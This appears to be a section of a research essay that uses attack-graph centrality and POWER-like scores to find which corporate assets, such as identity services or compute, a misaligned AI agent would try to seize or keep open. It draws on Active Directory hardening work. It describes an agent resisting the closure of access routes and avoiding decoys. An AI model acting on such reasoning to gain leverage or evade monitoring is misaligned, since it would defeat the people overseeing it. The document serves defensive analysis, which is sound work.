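Suppose a company wants to know which of its systems an AI agent would try to control if the agent's goals differed from the intended ones. The results about waypoints and holding positions apply to state graphs, in which each node is a situation, such as "the agent can use this account". The company probably already has a map of its cables and servers and might start there, but that map shows equipment rather than situations, and an agent can send traffic through a cable every day without having any reason to control it. A component is a convergent target only if holding it opens routes to many different goals, or if losing it closes them.

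### The switch and the identity service

If a firm has six computers, each linked only to a central switch that passes messages between them, the network is Freeman's star with the switch as its hub. The switch therefore has the highest possible betweenness.

An access graph of the same firm shows what each asset gives access to. An AI agent that starts with an ordinary user account can reach a factory's control console in one step. It can also reach the identity service, which controls who can use what. From the identity service, it can reach the firm's computing cluster, payments system or publishing system in one more step.

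Suppose the agent's goal requires exactly one of computing, payments, publishing and the console, and each is equally likely. The identity service lies on the shortest routes to three of the four, so its source-specific betweenness is 3/4. The switch lies on none of these routes, because the agent can send messages across it without controlling it.

The agent still depends on the switch, because it loses access to everything if the switch fails. It therefore has a reason to want the switch to keep working, as does everyone else in the firm. The switch would need a node in the access graph only if controlling it gave the agent a new ability, such as cutting off the factory. *VulRG* (2025), a method for deciding which software flaws to fix first, also uses two separate graphs. Its network communication graph models the routes an attacker might take to critical assets, and the other graph covers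 the dependencies within a system.

Security companies often use "access graph" more narrowly. Today's General Counsel's *Rethinking Identity Risk Through Attack Paths* describes access graphs as records of which users can access which resources. It contrasts them with attack graphs, which are closer to what the firm needs because they show how access to one asset leads to access to another.

Even this kind of access graph only summarizes the state graph. An agent that gains the payments system still has its user account, so its full state is the set of all the assets it holds. In the firm, the agent could hold 18 different sets of assets, two without the identity service (with or without the console) and 16 with it, while the access graph has only six nodes. Sawilla and Ou's *Identifying Critical Attack Assets in Dependency Attack Graphs* (2008) likewise distinguishes graphs whose nodes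 are whole states of a network from graphs whose nodes are single privileges or weaknesses. The smaller graph is adequate as long as gaining one asset never makes the agent lose another. If using the payments system set off an alarm that locked the user account, the order of the agent's moves would matter, and the analyst would have to use the state graph.

### How a safeguard moves the waypoint

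The firm now adds approvals to the identity service, so reaching it takes three steps instead of one. The marketing staff find this slow and arrange to publish through an outside contractor, which takes three steps from a user account. Publishing through the identity service takes four, so the shortest route avoids it. The identity service is now on the shortest route to two of the four goals, down from three.

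Neither change would have had this effect alone. The agent would have had to accept the delay if there were no contractor, and without the delay, the two-step route through the identity service would still have been shorter than the route through the contractor. If the approvals had added only one step, the two routes to publishing would have been the same length, and the share would have been 2.5 out of 4.

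The value of the identity service as a holding position changes differently. A simple POWER-like score for an agent that holds a set of assets $s$ is a weighted form of decay centrality:

$$H(s)=\sum_g w_g\,\gamma^{d(s,g)}$$

where $w_g$ is the probability that the goal is $g$, and $d(s,g)$ is the number of further steps the agent needs to reach it. With equal weights and γ = 0.9, the scores are:

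| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goals whose shortest route uses the identity service | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Score with the user account only | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Score with the identity service as well | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Score if the identity service is permanently out of reach | 0.23 | 0.41 |

The safeguard makes agents pass through the identity service less often on the way to their goals, but it also makes already holding the service more valuable. For an agent that does not know its goal, that value rises from about 0.07 to about 0.16, because acquiring the service later takes longer.

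The last row of the table matters for self-protection. Before the changes, an agent with only a user account would lose about 0.61 if the firm permanently closed the identity service to it, nine times what it would gain by taking the service early. As with the doorway between two rooms, the agent has little reason to seize the service while it can still reach it, but a strong reason to stop anyone from closing it. The contractor's route roughly halves this loss.

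*Network Modelling in Analysing Cyber-related Graphs* (2024) reports that, in a graph of attacks on online services, protecting a service lowered the centrality of the corresponding nodes. The effect on other nodes depended on whether the service came early or late in a chain of attacks. An analyst should therefore recompute the centrality scores after every protective measure.

### A procedure for defenders

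The firm's analyst could use the following procedure:

1. List the assets and what each one unlocks, including cases where an agent needs two assets together.
2. Choose plausible starting points and goals, and give each a weight.
3. From each starting point, calculate source-specific betweenness to find waypoints and a POWER-like score to find holding positions.
4. Repeat the calculation with other weights, discount factors and links.
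5. Protect the assets that rank high throughout, then start again with the protections included.

An AI agent's starting points are probably the easiest part to get right, because whoever deploys the agent decides its initial permissions. An agent that writes marketing copy might start with a user account and access to publishing. In the original graph, it would need the identity service for two of its three remaining possible goals.

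Goals are much harder to account for, since weighting them unequally can change every ranking. If the factory console is as likely to be the goal as the other three assets combined, the identity service's share is 1/2 before the safeguard and 1/3 after it. It ranks first among the waypoints in both cases. The contractor overtakes it only if publishing is more likely to be the goal than computing and payments together. The analyst could reasonably protect the identity service first, then look at the contractor if the agent's work involves a lot of publishing.

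Unsurprisingly, identity systems rank highest. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) computed betweenness for a 48-node graph of attack paths in a test network, and steps involving identity systems had the highest scores too.

### Ranking the nodes of an attack graph

Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on AI agents with varied goals. The closest tested practice is using attack graphs, which show how an intruder could move from one asset to another, to defend networks. Most of this work fixes a single goal, usually control of the whole network, and varies the starting point. Instrumental convergence concerns the reverse case, where the starting point may be known but the goal is not. Researchers who fix the goal assume a convergent target (an administrator's account that unlocks nearly everything) and study how to block the routes to it.

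Sawilla and Ou's method, AssetRank, is a relative of eigenvector centrality that takes goals into account. The score of asset $v$ satisfies

$$x_v\;\propto\;c\,p_v+\sum_u b_{uv}\,\delta_u\,x_u$$

where $p_v$ is how much the defender wants to deny $v$ to an attacker for its own sake, and $c$ sets the influence of this term. The sum runs over the assets $u$ that depend on $v$. If $u$ needs several things at once, each of them receives $u$'s full score, so $b_{uv}=1$. If any one of several things would do, they share the score between them. The factor $\delta_u$ is lower when attackers have other ways to get $u$ that the graph does not show.

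For example, suppose a goal requires two privileges. Getting the first requires two weaknesses together, and getting the second requires either of two others. AssetRank gives each weakness in the first pair a score of 0.164 and each in the second pair 0.082. This makes sense because repairing either weakness in the first pair blocks the goal, but the defender would have to repair both in the second pair to block it. Ordinary betweenness cannot represent that an agent needs two assets together.

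Sawilla and Ou also found that a substitute rises in rank when one step becomes harder. In one of their networks, two machines, C and D, were the only ways into an inner section, and the weaknesses on them each scored 0.032. The weakness on a third machine, B, which did not lead there directly, scored 0.017. When they made the weakness on C much harder to use than the others, its score dropped to 0.013, below B's, and D's rose to 0.045. The firm's contractor became important for the same reason.

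The largest test used a network adapted from a real industrial control system, with hypothetical weaknesses added. The graph had 129 nodes and 185 dependencies. The two weaknesses that AssetRank ranked highest matched the conclusion a person reached after studying the graph at length. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because agreement with an expert's reading of the same graph does not show that the ranking predicts what intruders do.

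Sawilla and Ou criticise an earlier method that applied PageRank to graphs in which each node is a state of the whole network, and measured the network's vulnerability by the chance of finding a random attacker in a goal state. They point out that this chance can fall when there are more ways to attack, because the attacker's time is spread over more states. Adding a weakness could therefore improve the network's score.

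### Cutting routes in Active Directory

Defenders have tested graph methods on much larger networks in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) reviews this work. The nodes are accounts, computers and groups, and the links are permissions and other relationships that let an intruder move from one node to another. Microsoft advises firms to sort the nodes into tiers, with the most critical in Tier 0, and to prevent any route from a lower tier to a higher one. Such routes keep appearing, however, and Ngo cites a 2025 survey in which about 70% of users had at least one route to Tier 0.

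Some commercial tools rank links by a "chokepoint" score. According to Ngo, one popular tool counts how many nodes can reach Tier 0 through a given link, while others count how many shortest routes to Tier 0 use it, a measure close to betweenness centrality with a fixed destination.

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, compared a method that uses the whole graph with rules that use only a node's own links, using data from an organisation with 197,631 machines and 91,563 accounts. They measured danger by how many other machines an intruder could reach from a given starting machine. They did not single out a few valuable machines to defend, because losing many ordinary ones would also be unacceptable. Their measure is much like the score of a very far-sighted agent with an unknown goal, so *Heat-ray* is closer to the question of convergence than most later work.

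The method searches for a small set of links whose removal would separate large parts of the graph, much as Q-Cut did for learning agents. An administrator accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the program learns which kinds of change are acceptable. But Dunagan and colleagues made these decisions themselves, using guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators. The table shows how many of 1,000 randomly chosen machines could still be used to start an attack that reaches more than 1,000 others.

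| Method | Dangerous starting machines per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Restrict the accounts with the most links | 776 |
| Restrict the groups with the most links | 503 |
| Both of these rules | 240 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The rules for accounts and groups multiplied the number of incoming links by the number of outgoing links, so they resemble degree centrality. They helped, but left several times as much danger as the full method. Over the ten rounds, Dunagan and colleagues accepted 1,745 of 9,000 suggestions, and the whole exercise took less than three hours. The results measure routes in the graph, not attacks prevented.

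Choosing links to block one at a time can fail even when each choice takes the whole graph into account. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Three starting accounts lead to one node, and two equally short routes lead from that node to the target. The defender can block two links. Blocking one of the two routes achieves nothing because the other is just as good, so a step-by-step method blocks two of the starting links. This leaves one account with a way through, whereas blocking both routes would have stopped all three.

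A later test used a synthetic graph of 5,997 nodes. The defender could block ten links, and the intruder had five possible starting points and a 95% chance of success at each step. The intruder's average chance of reaching the target was 0.308 against the best possible defence and 0.483 against the step-by-step defence. In a version of the graph that was almost a tree, with few alternative routes, the two defences did equally well in all ten trials. A ranking is therefore safest to rely on where assets have no substitutes.

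In the example with three accounts, betweenness would have found the right pair of links, since each carries half of three trips while each starting link carries only one. It did much worse in larger graphs. Zhang, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *A Scalable Double Oracle Algorithm for Hardening Large Active Directory Systems*, tested GoodHound, a free tool that finds a shortest route from each group of accounts to a high-value asset and ranks links by how many of these routes share them. The tool counts steps, but steps can differ in difficulty. If step $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the chance of completing a route is

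$$\prod_i p_i=e^{-L},\qquad L=\sum_i(-\ln p_i)$$

so the intruder's best route is the one with the smallest $L$, not the fewest steps. Four steps with a 95% chance each succeed 81% of the time, while two steps with a 50% chance each succeed only 25% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the smallest number of links a defender had to remove to block all the best routes, then removed the same number from the top of GoodHound's list. In most cases some of the best routes survived, and sometimes all of them did. Blocking them all by working down the list could take thousands of removals, when fewer than 20 well-chosen ones would have been enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GoodHound, which is designed to reduce the number of exposed users, not an intruder's best chance of success. The result still shows that a betweenness-like ranking can be a poor guide to which links to remove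 if it is based on the wrong route lengths and ignores the combined effect of removals.

These defences mostly assume that the intruder picks a route and keeps to it. Goel, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming*, model one that tries another route when a step fails. This brings back the full state graph, because the intruder's best move depends on everything it has gained and everything it has already tried. Its best chance of success from state $s$ is

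$$f(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,f(s')$$

which is an optimal value for one goal, without discounting. Averaging it over many goals would give something close to POWER, but Goel and colleagues consider only one. With 100 route segments, each of which has succeeded, failed or not been tried, there could be up to 3¹⁰⁰ states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. They therefore train a neural network to estimate $f$ and search for blocking plans that keep it low. On the smallest of their three synthetic networks the result was within 0.1% of the optimum, and on the larger two it beat the alternatives they tried.

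### Compute as a point of governance

Some proposals apply similar reasoning to the whole AI industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute, meaning the chips and data centres that run AI, is a practical place for governments to intervene. Large-scale use is easy to detect because it often takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips, but it is much harder to keep people from getting data, algorithms or trained models. Compute is also easy to measure, and a few companies dominate key steps in chipmaking. Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI and influence who builds which systems.

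Compute is a plausible convergent target too, because an AI agent could use more of it for almost any demanding task. But the best place to regulate developers may not be the asset an agent would seek. A factory that makes most of the world's advanced chips is a chokepoint in chip production, but an agent that wants to run a large calculation this week gains nothing from it. An account at a company whose chips are already running would be more useful. Controls on such accounts limit what an agent can do inside a large data centre, whereas restricting chip sales affects who can build one.

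Centrality can also understate the importance of compute. Suppose an agent needs compute for every possible goal and could get it from any of ten equally convenient providers. Each provider lies on only a tenth of the shortest routes and so gets a low score, even though the agent can't do without compute. An analyst would have to group interchangeable assets before scoring them. Protecting only one provider does very little, which is one reason to prefer rules that apply to all of them.

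A single node called "computing" may also be too coarse, because holding ten chips opens different routes from holding ten thousand. The argument from detectability applies to large-scale use, and an agent that needed only a modest amount of computing would be much harder to notice.

### Unknown routes, false confidence and published lists

A defender can score only the routes that appear in the attack graph. Zhang, Ward and Nguyen point out in *Practical Anytime Algorithms for Judicious Partitioning of Active Directory Attack Graphs* that many tools don't deal with all of these, because they remove some of the shortest routes without checking whether longer ones remain. Choosing a limited number of links to remove so that as many starting points as possible are cut off is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Their method keeps improving its answer for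 as long as the defender lets it run.

AssetRank partly accounts for routes outside the graph. In one test, two computers had equally serious weaknesses, but an attacker had an 80% chance of getting into the first by other means and a 40% chance for the second. The first weakness scored 0.031 and the second 0.041, because repairing a weakness is less useful when the attacker is more likely to get in another way. Someone has to supply these percentages, and estimates based on human intruders could be badly wrong for an AI system that finds routes people have overlooked.

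A ranked list can also give defenders too much confidence, because the GoodHound comparison suggests that the best routes could all remain after the top ten items have been dealt with. A better check is to remove those items from the model and count the goals an agent can still reach. Even a good plan goes out of date, because the links change whenever people sign in or gain permissions, so Ngo designs defences to work across many snapshots of a network.

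Ngo also studies where to place decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, for cases where the firm can't remove a link without disrupting its work. Decoys might be especially useful with AI agents. If an agent with a routine task keeps approaching a decoy that looks like an identity service, the firm learns something about what the agent seeks that it couldn't learn from any centrality score. But an agent that recognises decoys would avoid them, so an absence of alarms would be weak evidence of safety.

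The last difficulty is that attackers can use a list of what to protect as a list of targets. Dunagan and colleagues analysed only one organisation in detail because the data was "a map for how to compromise these machines". Guo and colleagues used synthetic graphs, noting that an organisation's real graph is sensitive. A general statement that identity services matter is of little use to an intruder, human or AI, but a detailed ranking for a named firm could save the intruder a lot of work.

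Randomising the defence can help when an intruder knows the graph. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) studies defenders who block links at random, so that the attacker can learn the probabilities but not which links are currently blocked. Suppose there are two equally good routes and the defender can guard only one. An intruder who knows which route is guarded will take the other, but if the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the guard stops the intruder half the time. Randomising protects the defence plan but not the list of valuable assets. Keeping that list secret prevents outsiders from checking whether the ranking is any good.
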